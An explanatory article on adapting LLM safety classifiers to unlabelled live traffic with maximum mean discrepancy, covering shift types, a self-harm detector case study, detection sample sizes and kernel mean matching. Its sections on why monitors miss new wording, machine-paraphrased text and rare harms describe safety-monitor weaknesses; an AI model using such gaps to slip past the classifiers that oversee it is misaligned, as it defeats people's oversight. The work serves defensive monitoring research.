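# Adapting Safety Classifiers to Unlabelled Live Traffic with Maximum Mean Discrepancy: Methods, Guarantees and Limits

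## Why would a safety classifier be adapted to live traffic without labels?

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation as harmful or harmless under a written policy. Companies that offer large language models run such classifiers alongside the main model to block or review misuse, and social networks and advertising platforms run similar ones on posts and ads. Developers train the classifier on examples people have labelled (the training data, or source). Once deployed, it scores live traffic (the target), which differs from those examples and comes without labels. Unsupervised domain adaptation tries to fit a model to the target using only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. One family of methods does this by making the two datasets match under maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between probability distributions.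 Most of the theory comes from general machine learning, not from work on moderation.

### From text to score to decision

OpenAI's 2022 moderation model has a fairly typical design. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model that converts a text into an embedding, a vector that represents it. Eight small output networks then use the vector to score the text, each for one category of content, such as harassment or self-harm. Other classifiers score a reply while the main model is still producing it. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that also surveys how AI companies screen traffic, describes an Anthropic classifier that rescores Claude's reply after every token (a word or piece of a word) and halts the reply once the score crosses a threshold.

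The effect of a flag depends on the product. On Claude.ai, a self-harm classifier triggers a banner with helplines, and Anthropic has it flag fiction about suicide as well as signs of real suicidal thoughts. "Harmful" here is shorthand for "this person might want the banner". In a two-stage system, a flag from a classifier that uses little compute sends the exchange to a more accurate one, so Anthropic points out that more false alarms are acceptable at the first stage.

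A safety classifier flags a text when its score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin than for earlier models and accepted that more harmless requests would be blocked. Developers commonly set the threshold by scoring a sample of ordinary traffic and picking the value at which false alarms become tolerable, so the threshold depends heavily on how the classifier scores ordinary text. In one experiment in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), the harmless half of a classifier's training set held only safe requests that contained an alarming word. The trained classifier gave 7 to 11% of ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, a score near 1. The threshold therefore had to rise to 0.9995, at which the classifier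 caught only 40% of the harmful test requests.

### Four kinds of shift

Write x for a text and y for its correct label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. P is the distribution of the training data and Q that of live traffic. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) uses the same setting, in which labels from Q arrive "only with delay or not at all". A joint distribution of texts and labels factors in two ways:

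P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

The usual definitions of shift say which factor changes and which stays put.

Under covariate shift, the mix of texts changes, P(x) ≠ Q(x), but the probability of each label given the text does not, P(y | x) = Q(y | x). Longer prompts are an example. Markov and colleagues found that OpenAI's production prompts were usually much longer than the texts in public moderation datasets, which often came from Twitter or Wikipedia. A long prompt that asks for a threatening letter is as harmful as a short one, but the training data may contain few such long prompts.

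Under label shift the share of harmful content changes, P(y) ≠ Q(y), while each class keeps its own distribution: P(x | y) = Q(x | y). Think of a wave of abuse in which an organised group sends three times the usual number of insults, in the usual words. The correct probability for an ambiguous text then moves too. If p and q are the shares of harmful texts in training and in live traffic, Bayes' rule gives

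Q(1 | x) / Q(0 | x) = [P(1 | x) / P(0 | x)] × [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

The last factor exceeds 1 during a wave of abuse. For most deployed classifiers it is far below 1, because developers prefer balanced training sets and harmful traffic is rare. If a text is 99% likely to be harmful when half of all texts are harmful, the same text is only 31% likely to be harmful when 0.45% of all texts are.

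Conditional shift means that the texts within a class change, so P(x | y) ≠ Q(x | y) for the harmful class, the harmless class or both. The standard case is new wording for an old harm, as when sellers of a banned drug adopt a code word. Harmless texts can change too. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, and it raised no false alarms when tested on hundreds of synthetic prompts. Then events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, and the deployed classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news.

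Concept shift is a change in the correct label for the same text, P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines the pure form, in which the distribution of texts stays the same, P(x) = Q(x). A policy change causes this kind of shift when, for example, a platform bans extreme dieting tips it used to allow. The same messages keep arriving, but their correct label changes.

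These definitions overlap, and real traffic rarely fits them neatly. If the drug sellers' code word is newly coined and the policy would always have counted it as harmful, P(y | x) has not changed, and the change is covariate shift as well as conditional shift. If the code word is the name of a fruit, messages that used to be innocent no longer are, and P(y | x) has changed too. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that a single change can satisfy the definitions of both covariate and label shift unless they include a further condition. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that neither assumption alone is enough for common adaptation tasks.

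The meaning of "conditional shift" varies between papers. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) uses it for a change in the label given the features, P(y | x), and *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) uses "conditional distribution shift" in the same way. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) uses "conditional shift" for a change in the features given the label, P(x | y). From here on, conditional shift means a change in P(x | y), and concept shift means a change in the right label for a text.

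### A self-harm detector meets chatbot logs

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, give an unusually clear account of a classifier failing after deployment. They trained a self-harm detector on posts from two Reddit forums. Posts from SuicideWatch counted as self-harm and posts from a general forum for teenagers as harmless. On held-out posts from the same forums the detector caught 96% of the self-harm posts and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the harmless ones. Zhang and Ren then ran it on 20,000 items from internal logs of prompts to language models and the models' replies. Five people had labelled each item, and only items on which all five agreed stayed in. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

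| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 32 | 57 | 89 |
| Not self-harm | 74 | 19,837 | 19,911 |
| Total | 106 | 19,894 | 20,000 |

Such a table gives several measures. Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is truly harmful, 89 of 20,000 or 0.45%. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, 32 of 89 or 36%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, 32 of 106 or 30%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, 74 of 19,911 or 0.37%. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is nearly useless at this prevalence, because a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 99.6% on the logs. The real classifier's accuracy rose from 97.2% on the Reddit posts to 99.4% on the logs, even though it missed most of the harmful texts.

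Label shift explains much of the lost precision. About half of the Reddit test posts were self-harm posts, a larger share than in the logs. If the detector had kept its Reddit recall and false positive rate on the logs, it would have produced about 85 true positives and 350 false positives, a precision of roughly 20%. Its actual precision was 30% because its false positive rate happened to fall.

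A change in the number of harmful texts can't explain the lost recall, because recall at a fixed threshold depends only on how those texts are distributed. The fall from 96% to 36% is also too large to be chance, even with only 89 harmful texts and a margin of error of about ten points either way. Conditional shift is one likely cause, since people write differently to a chatbot than to a support forum, and a model wrote many of the logged texts. Concept shift is probably another, because the "self-harm" label in training meant that somebody had posted in a particular forum, whereas in the logs it meant that five annotators had read the text and agreed.

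Zhang and Ren tried to isolate the effect of machine wording by having a model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. Recall fell 26 points to 70%, while the false positive rate rose only from 1.8% to 1.9%. They take this as proof that human and machine text differ, and note that over 98% of the pairs stayed close in meaning by an automatic similarity score. But in one of their two printed examples, the paraphrase omits the writer's sentences about being alone, so some of the lost recall may be due to missing content rather than wording.

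Human labelling repaired the detector. People checked the log items it had flagged, and Zhang and Ren added some of the false alarms to the training set as a third class. Recall on the log benchmark rose to 93% and precision to 82%. The new training examples came from the same logs as the benchmark, so these figures are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on other traffic. Still, an operator who can get labels from live traffic should use them.

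### Why the labels do not arrive

Harmful texts are rare, so they take a lot of work to find. According to Markov and colleagues, 0.04% of OpenAI's sampled prompts in 2022 involved self-harm and 0.017% involved threatening hate. In another random sample in the same paper, 0.09% of texts involved self-harm and 3.4% fell into any undesired category. The second self-harm rate is about twice the first, but the difference could be chance, because 0.09% is only about five texts if the sample was the 6,000 or so that the experiment called for.

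OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warns that these numbers may change materially as its methods improve. They do not continue the 2022 series, since both the product and the definition differ, but the order of magnitude is about the same. At 0.05%, annotators would have to read about 200,000 random messages to find 100 harmful ones, and a detector with the recall and false positive rate measured in the Reddit test would raise about 37 false alarms for every hit.

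OpenAI addressed this in 2022 with active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the texts that people label. Markov and colleagues selected some texts at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5. The share of self-harm among the selected texts rose to 1.85%, about twenty times the rate under random selection. But a harmful text with a confidently low score can enter such a sample only through the random part, where such texts are still rare.

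Labelling also takes work. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions to settle borderline cases, audited the annotators category by category, and sent whole batches of suspect examples back for relabelling when more than 30% of an audited portion was wrong. Even experts disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate model responses in mental health conversations, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

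Labels also arrive late. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, observes that a classifier whose accuracy drops from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until true labels arrive. The classifier's own confidence is a poor substitute, since it can stay high while accuracy collapses. Leong adds that a periodic offline check may find the problem only after days or weeks. Policies and abuse change faster than that. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, built a system to start enforcing against new kinds of violation within days.

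Privacy rules prevent human labellers from reading some traffic at all. Under the terms in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI does not keep eligible business customers' prompts or responses after processing a request, and its staff cannot review them. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention from business customers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). But by default no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations, and people review them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged something. OpenAI also reserves the right, where severe risk requires it, to withdraw zero retention from particular customers and have people review what its classifiers detect.

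When reviewers read only flagged texts, their labels show how many flags were false alarms, which gives the classifier's precision. Its misses go uncounted because nobody reads the texts it let through. Privacy terms can also restrict methods that need no labels. OpenAI, for example, does not train on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in, and this covers training on their unlabelled prompts.

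### What the unlabelled texts contain

Where an operator may use the texts but has no labels for them, unsupervised domain adaptation applies. The operator holds labelled pairs (x, y) from P and bare texts x from Q, and wants a classifier with few errors on Q. The error rate on live traffic is

error = q × (1 − recall) + (1 − q) × false positive rate

with q the live prevalence and both rates taken on live texts. All three quantities depend on labels. The bare texts reveal only the blend

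Q(x) = q Q(x | 1) + (1 − q) Q(x | 0)

and many combinations of prevalence and class distributions produce the same blend. A change in the blend is therefore hard to read. Leong's drift monitor compares recent classifier scores with older ones, and Leong notes that in the tests an alarm could reflect a new proportion of harmful prompts as well as new wording. A pure concept shift leaves the blend exactly as it was.

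Adaptation methods can infer more from unlabelled traffic by assuming that a particular factor has stayed fixed. This sometimes helps, and OpenAI's 2022 attempt at distribution alignment helped most when the team had no labelled traffic. But the same unlabelled data may fit several assumptions equally well. Without the annotators, Zhang and Ren would have known only that their detector flagged 106 texts out of 20,000. A perfect detector would have produced the same count on traffic with a prevalence of 0.53%. An operator therefore needs to know what can be learned about the classifier's errors from unlabelled traffic alone, and how much depends on the assumptions.

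## How does maximum mean discrepancy compare training data with live traffic?

Even without labels, an operator can compare the texts in the training data with those in live traffic. Maximum mean discrepancy reduces the comparison to one number. Most later work takes its definitions from *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012), a general statistics paper unrelated to moderation. Below, a and b are the embedding vectors of texts.

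### From a kernel to a distance

A kernel k(a, b) scores how similar two embeddings are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

which equals 1 when the embeddings coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls.

Every valid kernel k has a feature map φ that sends each embedding to a vector in a larger space, where k(a, b) is the inner product of φ(a) and φ(b). For the Gaussian kernel, that space has infinitely many dimensions. The formulas below use only inner products, so they can be evaluated using k without computing φ.

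The kernel mean embedding of a distribution is the average of its feature vectors, μ_P = E[φ(x)] for x drawn from P. An ordinary embedding represents one text, while a kernel mean embedding represents a whole distribution of texts. MMD is the distance between two of them:

MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖

Squaring this and multiplying out gives

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

where x and x′ are independent draws from the training distribution P, and y and y′ are independent draws from the live distribution Q. The first two terms are the average similarity within each dataset, and the third is twice the average similarity across them. If the datasets are alike, a training text resembles a live text as much as it resembles another training text, and the terms cancel.

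With m training texts and n live texts, averages over pairs replace the expectations:

estimate of MMD² = (1 / m(m − 1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2 / mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums skip i = j, because a text's similarity to itself is always 1 and would inflate the result. This makes the estimate unbiased, meaning correct on average, but it can be negative. A biased version includes the self-similarities and is never negative.

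### Four texts by hand

Suppose each embedding is a single number. The training texts sit at 0 and 1, the live texts at 2 and 3, and σ = 1. The kernel values are then:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.607 | 1 | 0.607 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.135 | 0.607 | 1 |

The only training pair and the only live pair each score 0.607. The four cross pairs score 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222. The unbiased estimate of MMD² is therefore 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.77.

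That number means little by itself, because multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies MMD² by the same constant, as *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out. A larger value can therefore reflect only a change of units. To judge whether the value is large, a permutation test pools the texts, reassigns them to the two sides at random many times, and recomputes the estimate each time. If P and Q are equal, the real split is no more likely than any other to give the largest value. Here there are only three ways to split the four numbers into two pairs, and they give 0.77, −0.12 and −0.64. The real split gives the largest value, but that would happen one time in three even if P and Q were equal, so four texts are too few to show a difference. With larger samples, the test reports a difference when the real value lies in, say, the top 5% of the recomputed values. According to *Maximum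 Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025), permutation is usually faster and more effective than working out the threshold from theory.

The test result applies to the whole batch. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses distribution tests this way to detect attempts to copy a language model by querying it. It checks whether a window of queries differs from normal traffic, even when each query looks plausible alone.

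### The largest gap in averages

The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from a second, equivalent definition. Take any function f that gives each text a number, and subtract its average on live traffic from its average on the training data. MMD is the largest gap that any function in a certain class can produce:

MMD(P, Q) = max over ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of ( E f(x) − E f(y) )

The class consists of weighted sums of kernel functions, f(t) = Σ aᵢ k(zᵢ, t), and the limits of such sums, which together form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The squared norm ‖f‖² is Σ aᵢ aⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ), and it grows when the function becomes taller or changes more abruptly. Maximum mean discrepancy uses only the unit ball, which is the set of functions with norm at most 1. Without that cap, doubling f would double the gap, and there would be no maximum.

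The definitions agree because f(t) is the inner product of f and φ(t), so the gap in averages is the inner product of f and μ_P − μ_Q. For an f of length at most 1, this is largest when f points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q, and the maximum is the length of that difference.

The function that reaches the maximum is called the witness function. Up to scale, its value at t is the average similarity of t to the training texts minus its average similarity to the live texts. In the example, its values at the four points are 0.73, 0.43, −0.43 and −0.73. An operator could sort live texts by this value and read the lowest ones to see what is new in the traffic.

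An integral probability metric is the largest gap between two datasets' averages of the same function, over a chosen class of functions. The class determines the metric. Total variation distance uses every function with values between 0 and 1. Wasserstein distance uses every function whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between those points. It is also called earth mover's distance because it equals the smallest average distance that the points of one dataset would have to move to turn it into the other.

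In the example, the Wasserstein distance is 2, since each training text has to move two units. If the live texts were at 20 and 21, it would be 20, but the biased MMD would rise only from 1.08 to 1.27, because a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 is already close to zero for texts three units apart. Wasserstein distance therefore keeps growing as two separated datasets move further apart, while Gaussian MMD levels off. But MMD needs only averages of kernel values, whereas Wasserstein distance requires solving an optimisation problem, and in d dimensions its sampling error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d). *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) collects error bounds that use these distances.

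### Choosing the kernel

With a poorly chosen kernel, MMD misses real differences. If the kernel is the inner product, MMD compares only the average embeddings of the two datasets. A polynomial kernel of degree two also detects differences in variance, but Gretton and colleagues note that it cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance but different shapes. A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different kernel mean embeddings, so that MMD is zero only when P = Q. Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic.

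This guarantee applies to the distributions of the embeddings, so if the embedding model gives a threat and a joke the same vector, no kernel on those vectors can tell them apart. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that two-sample tests can give different results for different representations of the same data. MMD also doesn't use labels, so it stays at zero after a pure concept shift such as a policy change.

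The choice of bandwidth σ matters a great deal in practice because the estimate goes to zero if σ is too small or too large. Each text resembles only itself when σ is tiny, and all texts resemble one another when it is huge. The median rule sets σ to the median distance between pairs in the pooled sample, which would be 1.5 in the example. Gretton and colleagues offered this rule as a heuristic compromise between the two extremes.

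The median rule can set the kernel bandwidth too wide or too narrow. In a two-dimensional experiment in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025), a test had to detect whether two distributions differed by more than a set tolerance. Its power, the chance of detecting a real difference, was 33% at the median bandwidth and 90% at three tenths of it. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) reports that, for 1,000-dimensional data that differed only in scale, power was 10.1% with the median rule and 96.6% with a much wider bandwidth.

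Text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, and there MMD can lose power even when its estimate is accurate. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, traced a common misconception to this point. The error of the estimate does not depend on the dimension, but the quantity being estimated may shrink as dimensions are added. They compared pairs of distributions while holding fixed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how hard two distributions are to tell apart. For two Gaussian clouds whose centres differ along one direction, with a bandwidth of the size the median rule picks,

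MMD² ≈ (gap between centres)² / (σ₀² (d + 2) e)

where σ₀ is the standard deviation in each direction, d the number of dimensions and e ≈ 2.718. In 768 dimensions, a common size for text embeddings, a gap of one standard deviation gives an MMD² of only about 0.0005. For Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel, the median rule did worse still, and MMD² shrank exponentially with dimension.

These examples assume that every dimension varies equally and independently. Real embeddings tend to vary along fewer directions, so the loss may be smaller, but the problem still appears on learned features. In *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026), a median-rule test on features from an image network detected a planted difference in 3 of 20 runs with 780 samples per side, and in every run with 10,000 or more. On synthetic 768-dimensional data, the median-rule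 test needed about ten times as many samples as tests with narrow bandwidths.

Another option is to learn the kernel. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) passed the data through a neural network before applying a Gaussian kernel. They trained the resulting kernel to maximise MMD² divided by the standard deviation of its estimate. This ratio determines the test's power for large samples and does not change when the kernel is rescaled. They trained on one part of the data and tested on the rest, because a kernel tuned on the test data would detect differences that were only noise. With 400 real images of handwritten digits and 400 generated ones, the learned kernel detected the difference 99.6% of the time, compared with 36% for a Gaussian kernel with an optimised bandwidth. The advantage was slight on particle-physics data with four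 features, where the rates were 40% and 38% for 3,000 samples. Learning seems to help most when distance in the original space is a poor measure of the difference that matters.

### Sampling error and cost

For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, Gretton and colleagues proved that the biased estimate of MMD differs from the true value by more than

2 (1/√m + 1/√n) + t

with probability at most 2 exp(−t² mn / 2(m + n)). With 10,000 texts a side, the error is below 0.08 with 95% probability. Quadrupling both samples halves it, which is the usual 1/√n behaviour. They describe such bounds as conservative, so the typical error is smaller.

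The error terms for the two samples are added together, so the smaller sample limits the accuracy. An operator with 10,000 labelled examples and a billion live messages still has the sampling error of the 10,000 examples.

Gretton and colleagues show with a simple construction that no fixed sample size guarantees a test will find every difference. They draw m² texts from P and define Q as the distribution that picks at random from that fixed list. Q differs from P, but m texts drawn from Q will usually contain no repeats, and without repeats they look exactly like m fresh texts from P. A small measured MMD is therefore weak evidence that two datasets match in every respect.

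The standard estimate compares every text with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the sample size. Ten thousand texts a side means about 200 million pairs, which is manageable. Gretton and colleagues also give a linear-time version that uses each text only once and can run on a stream, but its estimate is noisier. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) compares the linear-time version with other fast versions, including one that splits the data into blocks and computes MMD within each.

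### The arithmetic of rare harms

Suppose live traffic consists of the old traffic P plus a small share ε of some new kind of harmful text with distribution N:

Q = (1 − ε) P + ε N

Averages of mixtures are mixtures of averages, so μ_Q = (1 − ε) μ_P + ε μ_N. Subtracting μ_P leaves ε (μ_N − μ_P), and therefore

MMD(Q, P) = ε × MMD(N, P)

The same holds for Wasserstein distance and every other integral probability metric, because the gap in the average of any function f shrinks by the factor ε.

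Take ε = 0.0004, the share of self-harm prompts in OpenAI's 2022 sample. With a Gaussian kernel MMD can never exceed √2, so even if the new texts resemble nothing in the old traffic, the MMD between the old and new traffic is below 0.0006. Sampling noise in MMD is of order 1/√n. If D stands for MMD(N, P), the signal rises above the noise only when εD exceeds a multiple of 1/√n, which means

n of order 1 / (εD)²

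With D = 1, this is 1 / 0.0004² = 6.25 million texts from the live traffic and the same number from the old. By then, about 2,500 of the new harmful texts have already arrived.

Six million is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the constant depends on the kernel and on how certain the operator wants to be. Gretton and colleagues give two thresholds that hold for any distribution. Even the lower one would raise the figure to about 150 million at a 5% false-alarm rate. Halving D from 1 to 0.5 would quadruple the requirement.

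Gerber, Polyanskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing*, studied the same mixture in the search for new particles, where a few signal events are mixed with many background events. They proved that, for a fixed kernel and in the worst case over a broad class of distributions, any test needs on the order of 1/(εD)² observations, even when the tester has samples of both kinds of event. Having examples of the new harm therefore does not by itself remove this requirement.

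Computation is also an obstacle, since the standard estimate involves about 78 trillion pairs with 6.25 million texts a side. The linear-time version does not help, because it needs far more texts. When the distributions are equal, its noise in MMD² shrinks only as 1/√n, compared with 1/n for the standard estimate. The signal in MMD² is (εD)², so the linear-time version needs on the order of 1/(εD)⁴ texts, or 39 trillion.

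A generic test on millions of texts also detects harmless changes. If one message in 2,500 is suddenly about a new film, MMD may rise as much as it would for a new form of abuse. Label shift moves it too. If only the prevalence changes, from p to q, the algebra above gives

MMD(P, Q) = |p − q| × MMD(harmful, harmless)

The distance between a balanced training set and traffic with 0.45% harmful texts would thus be almost half the distance between the harmful and harmless classes, even if everybody wrote exactly as before. A change of size 0.0004 is easier to find by comparing new traffic with old traffic than with such a training set.

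### Focusing the kernel on harm

The requirement falls if the kernel responds mainly to texts that are rare in old traffic. Liu and colleagues show that with the kernel k(a, b) = f(a) f(b), MMD is the difference between the average of f on one dataset and its average on the other. If f is 1 for texts in some region of the embedding space and 0 elsewhere, MMD compares how often texts from each dataset fall into that region.

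Suppose a share b of old texts and a share r of the new harmful texts fall into it. The new texts raise the overall share by ε(r − b), while chance variation in a sample of n live texts has standard deviation √(b(1 − b)/n). Gerber and colleagues use this ratio of signal to noise to measure the strength of a discovery. For the signal to reach three standard deviations, the sample must contain

n = 9 b(1 − b) / (ε² (r − b)²)

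texts, assuming that a long record of old traffic has fixed b almost exactly. With ε = 0.0004:

| Region | Old texts inside (b) | New harmful texts inside (r) | Live texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 50% | 100% | 56 million |
| Focused on harm | 0.1% | 90% | 70,000 |
| Flags of the Reddit-trained self-harm detector | 0.53% | 36% | 2.4 million |

The numbers in the first two rows are invented. In the second row, about 70 of the 70,000 old messages would fall in the region, give or take 8, and the new harm adds 25. The third row uses the rates that Zhang and Ren measured on chatbot logs, and assumes that the detector catches the new harm as often as it caught self-harm there. The detector's low recall removes most of its advantage.

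No kernel can reduce the number of messages needed much below 1/ε. An operator needs about 7,500 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the new texts.

A focused kernel also misses new harm that falls outside the region, because r is then no larger than b. Liu and colleagues' deep kernel limits this risk by adding a small constant to the learned part and multiplying the result by an ordinary Gaussian kernel on the original inputs. The product remains characteristic, but differences that only the Gaussian part captures may again take millions of texts to detect.

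Learning where to focus a kernel requires examples. Gerber and colleagues' best tests detected 100 Higgs boson events among 1,000 background events at the standard physicists require for a discovery, but they relied on 2.6 million simulated events. Physicists could simulate the Higgs boson because theory had predicted it. An operator can similarly use labelled examples to focus a kernel on known harms. For a harm nobody has labelled, the only training examples are in the live traffic, where they make up one message in 2,500.

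## Can labelled examples be reweighted to match the traffic?

An operator who finds a difference between the training data and live traffic can try to correct for it by giving some labelled examples more weight. If live prompts are longer than the training texts, for instance, the operator gives long training examples more weight and retrains the classifier. Below, x₁ to x_m are the training texts, y₁ to y_m their labels and z₁ to z_n the live texts.

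### Weights and what they cost

A loss measures how wrong a classifier is on one text. Under covariate shift, the average loss on live traffic equals a weighted average over the training distribution:

E_Q[loss(x, y)] = E_P[β(x) × loss(x, y)], where β(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

Suppose half of the training examples are short and half are long, while live traffic is 10% short and 90% long. Each short example then gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and each long one gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8.

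Uneven weights make a training set less informative, because the examples with large weights dominate every average. The effective sample size shows how much information remains:

effective sample size = (Σ βᵢ)² / Σ βᵢ²

With 10,000 examples, the weights sum to 10,000 and their squares sum to 16,400, so the weighted set is equivalent to about 6,100 equally weighted examples, or 61% of the original number. If only 1% of the training examples were long, each long example would need a weight of 90, and the whole set would be equivalent to 123 examples, little more than the 100 long ones alone.

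The overall effective sample size can hide a larger loss among the harmful examples. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 examples are harmful and 4,500 of those are short, while 4,500 of the harmless ones are long. With weights of 0.2 for short texts and 1.8 for long ones, the effective sample size is 1,800 for the harmful examples and 4,600 for the harmless ones. The weights also cut the harmful share of the training set from 50% to 18%. Under covariate shift, 18% is the correct live prevalence, because short texts are still harmful nine times in ten and long ones one time in ten. Under another kind of shift, the live prevalence could be very different.

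### Kernel mean matching

The operator does not know P(x) or Q(x). Estimating both and dividing is risky, because a small error in the estimate of P can produce a huge weight where P is small. Huang, Smola and colleagues introduced a way around this in 2006, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*. Their method, kernel mean matching, picks the weights that bring the kernel mean embedding of the weighted training texts as close as possible to that of the live texts:

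minimise ‖ (1/m) Σ βᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ φ(zⱼ) ‖²

subject to 0 ≤ βᵢ ≤ B and | (1/m) Σ βᵢ − 1 | ≤ ε

The quantity to minimise is the squared MMD between the weighted training set and the traffic. Multiplying it out and dropping the part that does not involve β leaves a quadratic programme:

minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢ βⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ κᵢ βᵢ, where κᵢ = (m/n) Σⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ)

A training text that resembles many live texts has a large κᵢ, which pushes its weight up. The first term grows when many similar training texts all have large weights, which keeps a cluster of near-duplicates from being overcounted. The problem is convex, so standard solvers can find the best weights, and they do not need the labels.

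The cap B limits how much any one example can count. In the case with 1% long examples, a cap of 10 would raise the effective sample size from 1.2% to 55%, but long texts would make up only 10% of the weighted set instead of 90%. The tolerance ε is needed because even the correct weights do not average exactly 1 in a finite sample. Huang and colleagues recommend an ε of order B/√m. In their experiments, they set B to 1,000 and ε to 1 − 1/√m, which constrains the weights very little.

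With unlimited data and a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the solution is exactly Q(x)/P(x). With finite samples, Huang and colleagues show that even the correct weights leave a gap between the two means, and their bound on this gap is proportional to

√(B²/m + 1/n)

so the m labelled examples count in the bound as m/B². The number of dimensions does not appear. As with MMD itself, more live traffic cannot make up for a small labelled set.

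Retraining uses the same labelled examples and the same learning method, with each example's loss multiplied by its weight:

minimise (1/m) Σ βᵢ loss(xᵢ, yᵢ) + a penalty on complexity

Huang and colleagues tested kernel mean matching on standard benchmarks, such as breast cancer diagnosis, using deliberately biased training sets. It always beat unweighted training. In 13 of 23 experiments it was the most accurate method, beating even weights computed from the true sampling probabilities.

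A modern safety classifier may gain less from reweighting. In a later book chapter on the method, Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009) report the largest and most consistent gains for models that are too simple for the data. One of the 2006 experiments shows why by fitting a straight line to points from a cubic curve. No line fits the whole curve, so the weights determine which part it fits well. A model flexible enough to learn the correct label probabilities for every kind of text needs the weights less, because under covariate shift those probabilities are the same in both datasets. Fine-tuned language models are very flexible, but if few of the labelled examples are long, they may still learn long texts poorly, and reweighting doesn't add examples.

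### Overlap and a stable link between text and label

Reweighting can only change the proportions of texts that the training data already contains. If drug sellers adopt a code word that appears in no labelled message, the classifier cannot learn its meaning from those messages, however they are weighted. Reweighting can match P to Q only if every region of texts with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P.

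Kernel mean matching returns weights even when this condition fails. In the earlier example, the training texts are at 0 and 1, the live texts are at 2 and 3, and σ = 1. If the weights must average exactly 1, the text at 0 gets 0.24 and the text at 1 gets 1.76. The effective sample size is 64%, about as high as in the example with short and long prompts. But the biased MMD falls only from 1.08 to 1.02, so the weighted training set is still almost as far from the traffic as before.

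One remedy is to leave out live texts that have no counterpart among the labelled examples. *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) also gives each live text a weight between 0 and 1, and solves for these weights together with those of the labelled examples. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, solve a similar optimisation problem to predict the properties of drug molecules, and make no predictions for molecules with low weights. In moderation, the texts left out would tend to include new forms of abuse, and the operator would need another way to judge them.

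Reweighting also requires covariate shift, and label shift violates that requirement. Suppose a type of ambiguous insult is harmful 90% of the time in a balanced training set. If label shift reduces the prevalence of harmful text to 2% in live traffic, the insult would be harmful only 16% of the time there. Kernel mean matching assigns weights by text alone, so harmful and harmless examples of the insult get the same weight, and the retrained classifier still learns the 90% rate.

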